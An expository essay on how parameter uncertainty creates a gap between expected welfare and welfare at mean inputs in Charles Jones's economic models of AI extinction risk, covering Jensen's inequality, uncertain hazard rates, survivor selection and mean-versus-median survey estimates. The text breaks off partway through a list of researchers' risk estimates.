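# Expected welfare and welfare at expected parameters in economic models of AI catastrophe

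## Two ways to compute welfare when the inputs are uncertain

Economic models of AI catastrophe weigh the growth that advanced AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. Many of their inputs are uncertain, such as the yearly risk of extinction, the growth rate under AI and the effect of AI on ordinary death rates. A modeller can handle this uncertainty in two ways. The first is to choose a single value for each uncertain input, usually the mean, and compute welfare once, which gives *plug-in welfare*. The second is to compute welfare for every possible set of inputs and average the results, weighted by their probabilities, which gives *expected welfare*. Standard decision theory ranks policies by expected welfare. Plug-in welfare is a simpler approximation to it that is often inaccurate.

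Suppose consumption per person will grow for ten years at either 2% or 18% a year, with equal odds. With continuous compounding, the slow case multiplies consumption by 1.22 and the fast case by 6.05, so the average multiple is 3.64. The average growth rate is 10%, but ten years at 10% multiply consumption by only 2.72. The results differ because growth compounds, so growing eight points faster than the mean raises final consumption by more than growing eight points slower reduces it. A calculation that starts from the mean rate leaves out this asymmetry.

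### Jensen's inequality and the size of the gap

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the general result in 1906. If a function f is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward as compound growth does, then the average outcome is at least as large as the outcome at the average input:

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

X is the uncertain input, and E is the average using its probabilities. For a concave function, whose graph bends downward, the inequality is reversed. The two sides are equal if the graph is a straight line over the range of X, or if X is certain. A drawing of an upward-bending curve illustrates the original inequality. If a straight line joins two points on the curve, the middle of the line, which is the average of the two outcomes, lies above the curve.

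*Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions* (Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg, 2017) defines the *Jensen gap* of any function f, convex or not, as E[f(X)] − f(E[X]). For welfare, this is expected welfare minus plug-in welfare at the mean inputs. The plug-in calculation understates how good a policy is when the gap is positive and overstates it when the gap is negative.

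The sign of the gap depends on the outcome being measured as well as on the uncertain input. In the ten-year example, the gap is +0.92 for consumption but zero for the logarithm of consumption. The logarithm rises by 0.2 in the slow case and 1.8 in the fast case, which averages to 1.0, the same rise that 10% growth produces. Whether uncertainty about growth raises or lowers welfare therefore depends on how welfare varies with consumption.

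For modest uncertainty there is a simple estimate of the gap's size. Expand f around the mean μ, keep the terms up to the square of (X − μ), and average. The linear term drops out because deviations from the mean average to zero, which leaves

gap ≈ ½ f″(μ) × Var(X)

or half the curvature at the mean times the variance of the input. In the ten-year example the variance is 0.08² = 0.0064 and the second derivative of e^(10g) at g = 10% is about 272, so the estimate is 0.87 against a true gap of 0.92. That is close. Over thirty years, with the same two growth rates, the estimate is 58 and the true gap is 92.

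The estimate fails over thirty years because the curvature changes enormously between 2% and 18%, while the formula uses only its value in the middle. *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) gives bounds that account for this change. They use half the weighted average of the second derivative between the mean and each possible input. The gap lies between the variance times the smallest of these values and the variance times the largest. For a quadratic function the two bounds are equal and the estimate is exact. For other functions they can be very far apart, and in some of the paper's examples the upper bound is infinite.

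Skewed inputs add to the error in the second-order estimate. Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski show in *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (2025) that the true gap is at least as large as the estimate if the input has a long upper tail, the third derivative of f is positive and the fourth is nowhere negative. In one of Liao and Berg's examples, f(x) = e^(x/2) and the input is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The true gap is 0.351, but the estimate is only 0.206.

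When an input can take rare extreme values, the gap can be arbitrarily large even if the variance is fixed. Gao and colleagues construct an input that almost always equals its mean but has a small probability of jumping a distance *a* above or below it. If the function is the sum of the second and fourth powers of the deviation from the mean, the gap equals the variance times (1 + *a*²). Making the jump larger and less likely can therefore increase the gap without limit while keeping the variance the same. A belief that assigns a few percent probability to explosive growth and the rest to business as usual has roughly this shape, but with a jump in only one direction.

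Adding more terms to the expansion does not reliably improve the approximation. The Taylor series for log utility around a mean return μ converges only for returns up to 2μ, and *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility* (Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl, 1982) examines securities whose returns can exceed that limit. One returns 5.2 times the stake with probability 0.2 and 0.2 times the stake with probability 0.8, a mean of 1.2. Its true expected log utility is −0.96. The second-order formula gives −1.21, a poor approximation. Adding the third-order term gives +1.11, which makes the gamble look far better than a certain return of 1.2, whose log utility is 0.18. *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation* (Fahrenwaldt and Sun, 2020) proves that a higher-order polynomial need not be more accurate for power utility, the family that includes most of the utility functions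 in AI growth models.

The estimate works well in some settings. Whelan (2026) derived optimal investment portfolios from a second-order expansion and found that these portfolios capture at least 95% of the attainable gain in utility. But portfolio returns presumably cluster much more tightly around their mean than anyone's beliefs about growth under AI.

Where the estimate is unreliable, a modeller can average outcomes directly with a Monte Carlo simulation, which samples one set of input values from their distributions (a *draw*), computes the outcome, repeats this many times and takes the mean. Health economists have already debated whether to do this or to run a model once at the mean inputs. They compare treatments using Markov models, in which patients move between states of health with given probabilities. Wilson (2021) argued in *Methodological Note* that a single run at the mean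 inputs should never serve as the main result of a nonlinear model. Thom (2022) found in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Analysis of a Simple Markov Model* that switching methods could change the conclusion even in a very simple model with two treatments and three health states.

### Jones's two models of growth and extinction

Much of the economics of advanced AI concerns growth alone. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) distinguishes that work from research in which the risk depends on the decision to pursue growth, and its leading example of the latter is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. The derivations and numbers appeared a year earlier in his working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential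 Risk?* (2025) examines spending on safety. Jones does not give a precise answer to the 2024 question because it depends on parameters that nobody can determine precisely. His models are therefore useful for studying the effects of parameter uncertainty.

In the first model society chooses how long to run advanced AI. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The growth rate under AI is g, and δ is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume c₀e^(gT) each year for ever, and welfare is

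W(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

for N people, a rate of time preference ρ, and a utility function u that converts a year's consumption into welfare. N and ρ scale the whole expression and have no effect on the best T.

This W averages over survival and extinction, but not over g and δ, each of which takes one value at a time. Jones's published results are therefore plug-in results in the sense defined above.

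Running the AI a little longer costs a chance δ of losing u(c), and brings a gain of g·c·u′(c), where u′ is the value of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, that is, when

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. Policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Annual consumption per person is around $40,000.

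The rest depends on the utility function. Jones uses CRRA utility (the letters stand for constant relative risk aversion), a standard choice in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The parameter γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At consumption c, one more unit is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption cuts that value to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

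The utility function includes the constant ū because extinction is a possible outcome. In most economic problems, adding a constant to utility doesn't affect the choice, since it raises every option equally. When extinction is possible, the constant raises utility only in the outcomes where people are alive, so it can change the choice. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, but any other number would do as long as the utility of living shifted by the same amount. For γ above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive ū extinction would count as an improvement. If today's consumption equals 1, a life-year worth 6 requires ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

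For γ above 1, that same negative term shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it, whereas log utility has no upper bound. With γ = 2, today's consumption gives a utility of 6, ten times as much gives 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7.

How long it is optimal to run the AI depends heavily on γ. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the optimum under log utility is 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the optimum is 4.5 years, with a 57% rise in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, it is 2.4 years, with a 2% risk. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5, below the 6 that a life-year is already worth, and for all three values of γ it is optimal never to start. Jones describes both hazard rates as "completely made up".

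The second model does without a hazard rate. AI carries a *one-time risk*, a single probability of catastrophe at the moment of adoption, with no further AI risk afterwards. (Jones uses δ for this too, though it is now a probability and not a rate.) Growth and mortality then stay constant for ever. Welfare adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, and with births at rate b and deaths at rate m, the model scales down future welfare at the *effective discount rate* r = ρ − b + m. The sum splits into two parts. The constant ū contributes ū/r per person. The negative term shrinks at the rate (γ−1)g as consumption grows, on top of the discounting, so that

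U(g, m) = N₀ū/r + [N₀c₀^(1−γ)/(1−γ)] × 1/(r + (γ−1)g)

A planner should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI). The *risk cutoff* is the value of δ that makes the two equal:

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

Jones assumes growth of 2% without AI and 10% with it. Mortality is 1% a year (a life expectancy of 100 years), and ρ − b is also 1%, so r = 2%. Today's consumption and population are set to 1, and the unit of welfare is one year of today's consumption per person. For γ = 2, welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. The cutoffs that follow are Jones's published figures. We calculated the welfare levels, and other worked numbers without a source, from Jones's formulas.

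| γ | Ceiling on utility (ū) | Welfare without AI | Welfare with AI, 10% growth | Risk cutoff, 10% growth | Risk cutoff, infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

With γ = 2, growing five times as fast forever adds about 5% to welfare, so it is worth about a 5% risk of losing everything. Most of the 325 comes from people being alive at all, and extra consumption barely changes that part. Longer lives can increase it much more, so if AI also halves the mortality rate, Jones's cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29%.

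Two of Jones's remarks affect how far such figures can be trusted. The planner in these models treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones concedes that many people would think extinction worse. Jones also observes that growth and danger probably go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is the kind most likely to be dangerous. Treating growth and risk as independent ignores this link and tilts the calculation toward adoption, because if high growth comes with high risk, the futures that AI would improve most are also the most likely to end early.

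### When a gap changes the verdict

A choice between policies compares two welfare levels, and each has its own gap. In Jones's second model, let *race* mean adopting AI and *pause* mean forgoing it. The lead of the race in expected welfare is

(plug-in welfare of race − plug-in welfare of pause) + (gap of race − gap of pause)

Uncertainty changes one policy's lead over another only if it changes their welfare by different amounts. With γ = 2 and a one-time risk of 4%, plug-in welfare is 0.96 × 341.7 = 328 for the race and 325 for the pause, so the race leads by 3. If uncertainty about some input adds 10 to both figures, the race still leads by 3. If it adds 10 to the race and 14 to the pause, the pause leads by 1. A modeller who knows only that uncertainty raises the welfare of the race therefore has no grounds for preferring it.

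Gaps that look common to both policies sometimes are not. Suppose an uncertain input adds 100 to the welfare of any future in which humanity survives. The pause gains the full 100, but the race gains it only with probability 0.96, so its gap is 96. The difference of 4 is larger than the race's lead of 3, so it eliminates that lead. The gaps cancel fully only if the input adds the same amount to both policies after allowing for the chance of extinction. An input also cannot change the risk cutoff δ*, however uncertain it is, if it multiplies both welfare levels by the same factor, independently of everything else, because δ* depends on their ratio.

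Uncertainty about the one-time risk δ creates no gap between expected welfare and welfare at expected parameters if δ is independent of the other inputs. The expression (1 − δ) × U(AI) is linear in δ, so a planner needs only the mean of δ.

### Growth rates, doubling times and the choice of units

Another weakness of plug-in welfare is that it depends on how the modeller writes the input down, even when there are no policies to compare. If growth under AI is 2% or 18% with equal odds, as before, the mean rate is 10%. A modeller with the same beliefs could instead average the doubling times, which are 34.7 and 3.9 years. Their mean is 19.3 years, which corresponds to growth of 3.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the growth rates gives 6%.

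All three growth rates are means of the same uncertain quantity, but they can lead to different decisions. For γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a risk cutoff of 4.9% at a growth rate of 10%, 3.7% at 6% and 2.2% at 3.6%. If AI carried a one-time risk of 3%, a modeller who averages growth rates (10%) would adopt it and one who averages doubling times (3.6%) would refuse, even though both hold the same beliefs about the world.

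Averaging doubling times amounts to taking the harmonic mean of the growth rates, and averaging logarithms amounts to taking the geometric mean. For positive numbers that are not all equal, the harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean. Liao and Berg generated 100 random numbers between 10 and 100 and found an ordinary mean of 54.8, a geometric mean of 47.5 and a harmonic mean of 39.1. The differences grow as the numbers become more spread out, so the choice of unit matters most for the inputs that people know least about.

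A modeller could use the median instead. That removes the ambiguity, because the median doubling time corresponds to the median growth rate, but welfare at the median can still be far from expected welfare.

The second-order estimate of the gap also depends on whether the expansion is in consumption or its logarithm. Skoulakis (2012) compared two Taylor approximations to expected CRRA utility, one in an investment's gross return and one in the log of that return, and found the logarithmic version reliable across a wide range of cases. A mathematical reason to prefer logarithms is that, when γ differs from 1, the varying part of CRRA utility is an exponential function of log consumption, and the series for an exponential converges everywhere. The series in consumption itself diverges beyond twice the mean, as it does for log utility.

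Expected welfare is the same whether growth is expressed as a rate or as a doubling time, because each possible value is converted to welfare before averaging. With γ = 2, welfare after adoption is 325 if growth is 2% and 345 if it is 18%, so the average is 335 and the cutoff is 3.0%. A doubling time of 34.7 years is equivalent to growth of 2%, so it also gives welfare of 325.

This holds only when the beliefs are the same. Suppose one person thinks the growth rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 2% to 18%, and another thinks the doubling time is equally likely to be anywhere from 3.9 to 34.7 years. These ranges are equivalent, but the first person gives a 90% chance that growth will exceed 3.6%, while the second gives 50%. They will correctly compute different values for expected welfare because their beliefs differ.

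## Uncertain annual risk and the chance of surviving many years

Nobody knows the hazard rate δ in Jones's first model. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. At the mean rate of 1%, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving 40 years of advanced AI. But the chance is 100% if the rate is zero and 45% if it is 2%, so the expected chance of survival is 72.5%. Cutting the rate from 1% to zero raises the chance of survival by 33 points, while increasing it from 1% to 2% lowers the chance by only 22, because some of the added risk falls on cases where humanity would not have survived anyway.

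### Survival is convex in the hazard rate

The survival probability e^(−δT) is convex in δ because its second derivative, T²e^(−δT), is always positive. By Jensen's inequality, the expected survival probability is therefore at least as high as the survival probability at the mean hazard, whatever the distribution of δ.

While δT is small, that derivative is close to T², so the second-order estimate of the gap becomes

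gap ≈ ½ × Var(δ) × T²

Doubling the horizon therefore quadruples the gap at first. The model of extinction risk and impatience in *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) helps to explain this quadratic growth. It assumes a known extinction risk M in each period, so humanity survives t periods with probability (1 − M)^t. If M is instead uncertain but the same in every period, there is no gap after one period, because 1 − M is linear in M. After two periods the gap is exactly the variance of M. After t periods it is roughly the variance times t(t − 1)/2, the number of pairs of periods.

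A convenient belief to work with is the exponential distribution, which puts the most weight on hazards near zero and has a long upper tail. With a mean of 1% a year, it gives a 5% chance that the hazard exceeds 3%. Averaging e^(−δT) over an exponential distribution with mean μ gives a simple formula:

E[e^(−δT)] = 1/(1 + μT)

| Years | Survival at a known 1% hazard | Expected survival, exponential hazard with mean 1% | Equivalent constant hazard | Average hazard in surviving worlds |
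|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.005% | 99.010% | 0.995% | 0.990% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 0.95% | 0.91% |
| 40 | 67.0% | 71.4% | 0.84% | 0.71% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 50.0% | 0.69% | 0.50% |
| 200 | 13.5% | 33.3% | 0.55% | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9.1% | 0.24% | 0.09% |

After one year the gap is only 0.005 percentage points. After ten years it is about 86 times as large, slightly less than the hundredfold increase given by the T² rule. By year 40 the rule gives a gap of 8 points, but the true gap is 4.4. The gap peaks at about 20 points after roughly 250 years, then shrinks because both survival probabilities are approaching zero. After 10,000 years, the probability of survival is about 4 × 10^(−44) with a known hazard of 1%, but still about 1% with the exponential belief.

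### Why the average hazard falls among surviving worlds

The last two columns of the table fall over time even though the hazard in each possible world stays constant. Worlds with high hazards tend to end early, so a growing share of the surviving worlds have low hazards.

Demographers know this effect well, because frail people die first. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give an example with two groups. One group, initially 80% of the population, faces a constant hazard of 6% a year, and the other faces a constant hazard of 1%. The average hazard falls from 5% to 1.4% after 75 years, because by then only 9% of the survivors belong to the high-hazard group. Vaupel and Yashin suggest that this could also explain why released convicts become less likely to reoffend over time. The incorrigible return to prison early, leaving mostly the reformed, so the rate can fall even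 if no individual changes.

Humanity has only one world, so here the proportions must be read as degrees of belief. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a study of why things that have lasted a long time often last much longer, shows that both readings lead to the same formula. Each year of survival is evidence against high hazards, and Bayes' rule reduces their weight by exactly the fraction of high-hazard worlds that would have ended. If the belief about the annual hazard starts as an exponential distribution with mean μ, it stays exponential, and its mean after t years is μ/(1 + μt). Someone who starts with a mean of 1% and sees humanity survive a century should then expect a hazard of 0.5% a year, even though the technology has not become any safer. Ord compares this to observing a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life, whose physical properties stay the same while the observer learns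 about them.

The speed of the decline has a simple formula as well. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, prove that the average risk among survivors falls at a rate proportional to the variance of risk among them. For a constant but unknown hazard, this becomes

d/dt E[δ | survival to t] = −Var(δ | survival to t)

The decline stops only when the survivors all face the same hazard.

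It is often useful to summarise an uncertain hazard by one number. The *equivalent constant hazard* is the known hazard that would give the same chance of surviving T years:

h(T) = −ln(E[e^(−δT)]) / T

This rate equals the average hazard in surviving worlds, averaged over the years from 0 to T. It starts at the mean hazard and falls as T grows, but more slowly than the current hazard because it includes the early years, when the average hazard is higher. For the exponential belief it is ln(1 + μT)/T, or 0.84% over 40 years and 0.55% over 200, so no single hazard rate can replace the distribution at every horizon. A modeller who chooses δ to match the survival probability at 40 years will understate survival at 200.

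### Frailty, failing machines and hyperbolic discounting

Researchers in several fields derived this mathematics independently. The founding paper in demography is *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, in which Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for longevity. They concluded that standard life tables, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. In later work by Vaupel and Yashin, frailty multiplies a baseline hazard and follows a gamma distribution. If the baseline hazard is constant at c and frailty has mean 1 and variance σ², the hazard observed in the whole population at age a is c/(1 + σ²ca). When σ² is 1, frailty is exponentially distributed and the average hazard is proportional to the fraction still alive, so it has halved when half the population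 has died.

Engineers encountered this problem with the air conditioning systems of jet airplanes. When they pooled failure times across a fleet, the failure rate seemed to decline over time. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 article, Proschan (2000) found that each airplane's failures, taken separately, followed an exponential distribution, meaning a constant failure rate.

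The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou applied the idea to impatience in 1998. An animal that stores food may lose it to a raider before eating it. If the hazard of loss is constant and known, the expected value of the store declines exponentially with delay. Most people and animals instead discount hyperbolically, in proportion to 1/(1 + kD) for a delay D, which falls steeply at first and more slowly later. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains Sozou's proposal that an animal unsure of the hazard should weight each possible rate by its probability. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* says that Sozou assumed an exponential distribution of rates with mean k. Averaging the exponential declines over that distribution gives exactly 1/(1 + kD). The same formula gives humanity's chance of surviving AI risk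 for D years when the annual hazard is constant but uncertain in this way.

Selection of this kind is hard to distinguish from a real decline in danger, as data on AI agents show. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. He warned in a footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, pooling them would produce an apparently falling hazard. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found falling hazards for every model tested. But the mixture of easy and hard tasks could still account for some or all of that fall. The problem is worse for extinction, because there are no repeated trials to separate the two explanations.

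### The importance of hazards near zero

Over long horizons, expected survival depends mostly on how much probability the modeller gives to very low hazards. The beliefs below all have a mean hazard of 1% a year.

| Belief about the hazard rate | Survival, 40 years | Survival, 200 years | Survival, 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 67.0% | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.5% plus an exponential amount with mean 0.5% | 68.2% | 18.4% | 0.1% |
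| Uniform between 0 and 2% | 68.8% | 24.5% | 5.0% |
| Exponential | 71.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| Zero or 2%, equal odds | 72.5% | 50.9% | 50.0% |

The last two beliefs also have the same variance, so their gaps are almost identical over the first few years. After 1,000 years, the chance of survival is 9% under one and 50% under the two-valued belief, because the latter includes an even chance that there is no danger.

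Ord shows that if beliefs about the annual hazard are uniform starting from zero, the chance of survival eventually declines only in inverse proportion to time. If the hazard is certain to exceed some positive floor, the long-run decline is exponential. In the second row of the table, the equivalent constant hazard falls toward 0.5% rather than zero. A modeller who thinks the annual risk from advanced AI cannot be below some positive minimum should therefore expect uncertainty to have a much smaller effect on survival over the centuries, even if the uncertainty above that minimum is wide.

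The hazard might also rise as AI becomes more capable. Ord finds that the average hazard among survivors can still decline if each world's hazard grows as a power of time, but not if it grows exponentially. The Jensen gap can remain large even when the average hazard rises. Suppose the hazard starts at an exponentially distributed level with mean 1% and grows by 10% a year in every world. After 40 years the average hazard among surviving worlds has risen to 8.6%, and by the formulas of Vaupel and Yashin it levels off at 10%. Expected survival over the 40 years is 16%, compared with 0.5% for a world that starts at the mean hazard.

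### A running hazard and a one-time risk

Uncertainty has no such effect in Jones's second model, where the risk is taken once and survival is 1 − δ, so only the mean of δ matters. Running AI for 40 years at a known hazard of 1% a year gives a 33% chance of extinction, or 67% survival. If the yearly hazard is instead uncertain, with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1%, expected survival rises to 71%. If a modeller enters the 33% as a one-time risk, expected survival stays at 67% even when that risk is equally likely to be zero or 66%. Whether uncertainty about the danger produces a gap therefore depends on whether the model uses a running hazard or a one-time risk.

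The cumulative hazard H, the hazard rate added up over time, connects the two descriptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to 0.12 and so to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11%. Because this conversion is nonlinear, averaging hazards and averaging probabilities give different answers, just as averaging growth rates and averaging doubling times did. In the opening example, annual hazards of zero and 2% correspond to 40-year extinction probabilities of zero and 55%. Averaging these probabilities gives 27.5%, and so the correct survival probability of 72.5%. The plug-in error arises when a modeller averages the hazards first. A modeller who starts from direct estimates of the probability of extinction by a given date has no such error to correct at that date, but needs to know how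 the probability builds up over time to use those estimates for other dates.

Whether a running risk or a one-time risk is the better description depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates *state hazard*, which accumulates for every month that a model of a given capability exists, from *step hazard*, which accumulates for every unit of capability gained, however quickly developers gain it. State hazard is clearly a running risk. Step hazard resembles a one-time risk because time alone does not add to it, but a large gain in capability consists of many steps. If every step carries the same unknown hazard, the probability of survival is again convex in that hazard, with the amount of capability gained replacing the number of years. It is linear only if the modeller states a single probability of catastrophe for the entire gain.

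Some models combine the two. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which prices AI stocks, has an annual probability p of a singularity, an abrupt transformation of the economy by AI, and a separate probability ξ that it causes extinction. If a singularity can occur only once, humanity survives T years with probability 1 − ξ + ξ(1 − p)^T. This is linear in ξ and convex in p, so uncertainty about p, holding its mean fixed, raises expected survival by an amount proportional to ξ. If ξ is 20% and p is exponentially distributed with mean 1%, the expected probability of surviving 40 years is 0.9 percentage points higher than if p were known to be 1%. The difference would be 4.4 points if a singularity always caused extinction.

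### The effect on racing and pausing

Suppose the race means running advanced AI for 40 years in Jones's first model, and the pause means never starting it. With log utility, welfare per year is 6 today and 10 after 40 years of growth at 10%, leaving out the factor N/ρ that both policies share. The pause carries no AI risk, so its welfare is 6 whatever the hazard. The race's welfare is 0.670 × 10 = 6.7 at a known hazard of 1% and 7.1 with the exponential belief, so uncertainty about the hazard makes the race look better relative to the pause.

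If the mean hazard is 1.5%, the race's plug-in welfare is 5.5, which is less than the pause's, but its expected welfare under an exponential belief is 6.25, which is more. The ranking changes in the same way for any mean hazard between about 1.28% and 1.67%.

A reversal requires both wide uncertainty and a long race. Jones remarks that the range of uncertainty about δ surely includes both 1% and 2%. If δ were equally likely to be either, with no other possibilities, the expected welfare of the race would be 5.6 and the pause would still be better. With γ = 2 and a 1% hazard, Jones's best policy is to run the AI for only 4.5 years. Over that time, the exponential belief raises the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the race's lead grows only from 0.082 to 0.088.

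Uncertainty also raises the expected welfare of pausing if the pause is not perfectly safe. In Gan's terms, pausing stops the step hazard, but the state hazard from existing models continues. If this remaining hazard is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.5% a year, uncertainty about it raises the chance of surviving 40 years under the pause by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.09 in welfare. That offsets about a fifth of the 0.44 that uncertainty added to the welfare of racing at a mean hazard of 1%.

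So the effect favours racing when we start from the mean hazard. Starting from the median can reverse the error. The median of the exponential belief is 0.69%, which gives 76% survival over 40 years, more than the correct 71%.

### If the hazard changes from year to year

Selection works only if a world that is dangerous this year is likely to be dangerous next year too. If each year's hazard is instead an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1%, expected survival is 1/1.01 for one year and 1/1.01⁴⁰, or 67.2%, for 40 years. The gap shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 0.13. The equivalent constant hazard is 0.995% at every horizon, because past survival is no evidence about future hazards. If the annual extinction probability, rather than the hazard, is redrawn independently each year, as in a version of Growiec and Prettner's model with a new M each year, the gap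 is exactly zero, because no two years share the same unknown risk.

In general, the gap depends on the variance of the cumulative hazard. If the annual hazard has variance σ², the cumulative hazard over T years has variance σ²T² when the annual hazard is unknown but fixed, and only σ²T when it is drawn independently each year, because high-hazard and low-hazard years then largely cancel.

The same condition appears in research on discounting. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, found that uncertainty substantially lowers the appropriate discount rate for the distant future when the rate is highly correlated over time. They compared a random walk, in which changes persist, with a model in which the rate returns to a long-run mean. The working-paper version, *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), describes the two as indistinguishable on two centuries of American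 interest-rate data. There is no comparable record for AI extinction risk. Some of the unknowns presumably persist, such as how hard it is to make a very capable system safe, while others, such as who runs the leading systems and under what rules, could change within a few years.

Sometimes uncertainty about the hazard changes which option is better only if the hazard stays the same for decades. In the 40-year race with a mean hazard of 1.5%, the pause is worth 6. The race is worth 5.5 if the hazard changes every year, 5.7 if it changes every decade, and 5.9 if it changes only once, after 20 years. If the hazard stays fixed throughout, the race is worth 6.25, which is more than the pause.

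## Mean, median and geometric mean of catastrophe estimates

The comparisons so far took the mean hazard as given, but a modeller has to calculate it from estimates that can differ a hundredfold. The mean of such estimates depends almost entirely on the highest ones. Suppose the annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 3.7%, and the top value accounts for 90% of it. Raising the top value to 20% would almost double the mean, to 7.0%, without changing the median. Lowering the bottom value to zero would barely change the mean.

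For a one-time risk, only the mean matters, so this sensitivity to the highest estimate is correct. A one-in-three chance of a 10% risk counts as much as a known 3.3% risk, and a planner who uses the median ignores that chance.

### How far the mean can exceed the median

Modellers often describe beliefs that span several orders of magnitude with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation σ, then

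mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

The ratio of the mean to the median grows quickly with σ. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the hazard is within a factor of 10 of the median. Then σ is 1.4 and the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the range is a factor of 100 instead, σ doubles to 2.8 and the mean is 50 times the median. With σ = 1.4, values more than seven times the median account for half of the mean, though their combined probability is only 8%.

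The lognormal formula for the mean is unreliable for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With a median of 1% and σ = 2.8, it gives a mean of 50%, but 5% of the distribution lies above 1. Replacing those impossible values with 1 lowers the mean to 11%.

The median also limits the mean, whatever the distribution. If the median probability is m, half of the distribution lies at or below m and the rest cannot exceed 1, so the mean is at most (1 + m)/2. By the same reasoning, it is at least m/2. A median of 5% therefore allows any mean from 2.5% to 52.5%, or up to 10.5 times the median. With a median of 50%, the mean can be at most 75%, or 1.5 times the median.

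Hazard rates, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. A hazard of 3 a year, for example, means a 95% chance of catastrophe within the year. The lognormal formula is therefore valid for hazards, but if σ is large enough, the mean will depend on values that the modeller never seriously considered.

### Means and medians in surveys

AI researchers' answers are skewed in the same way. A large 2023 survey asked them for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution of the 1,321 answers. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The lower half of the answers, all 5% or less, contributes at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the upper half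 contributes at least 84% of it. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and median would have a 95th percentile of 62%, not far below the actual 70%.

The choice between the mean and the median matters in Jones's second model. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the risk cutoff is 4.9%, almost exactly the researchers' median and less than a third of their mean.

The gap between mean and median is much smaller in groups whose estimates are high or close together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so its answers are poor evidence of what experts think, but they illustrate how the 100% ceiling on probabilities limits how far the mean can exceed a high median.

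Kauk also asked 241 large language models the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement doesn't give a modeller reason to narrow the range because, as Kauk points out, the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the training data, including published expert polls.

None of these figures is an annual hazard, because the question has no end date. Researchers who do give a date can differ enormously. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates:

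- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. That corresponds to a constant hazard of at least 1.1% a year.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which corresponds to about 40% a year.
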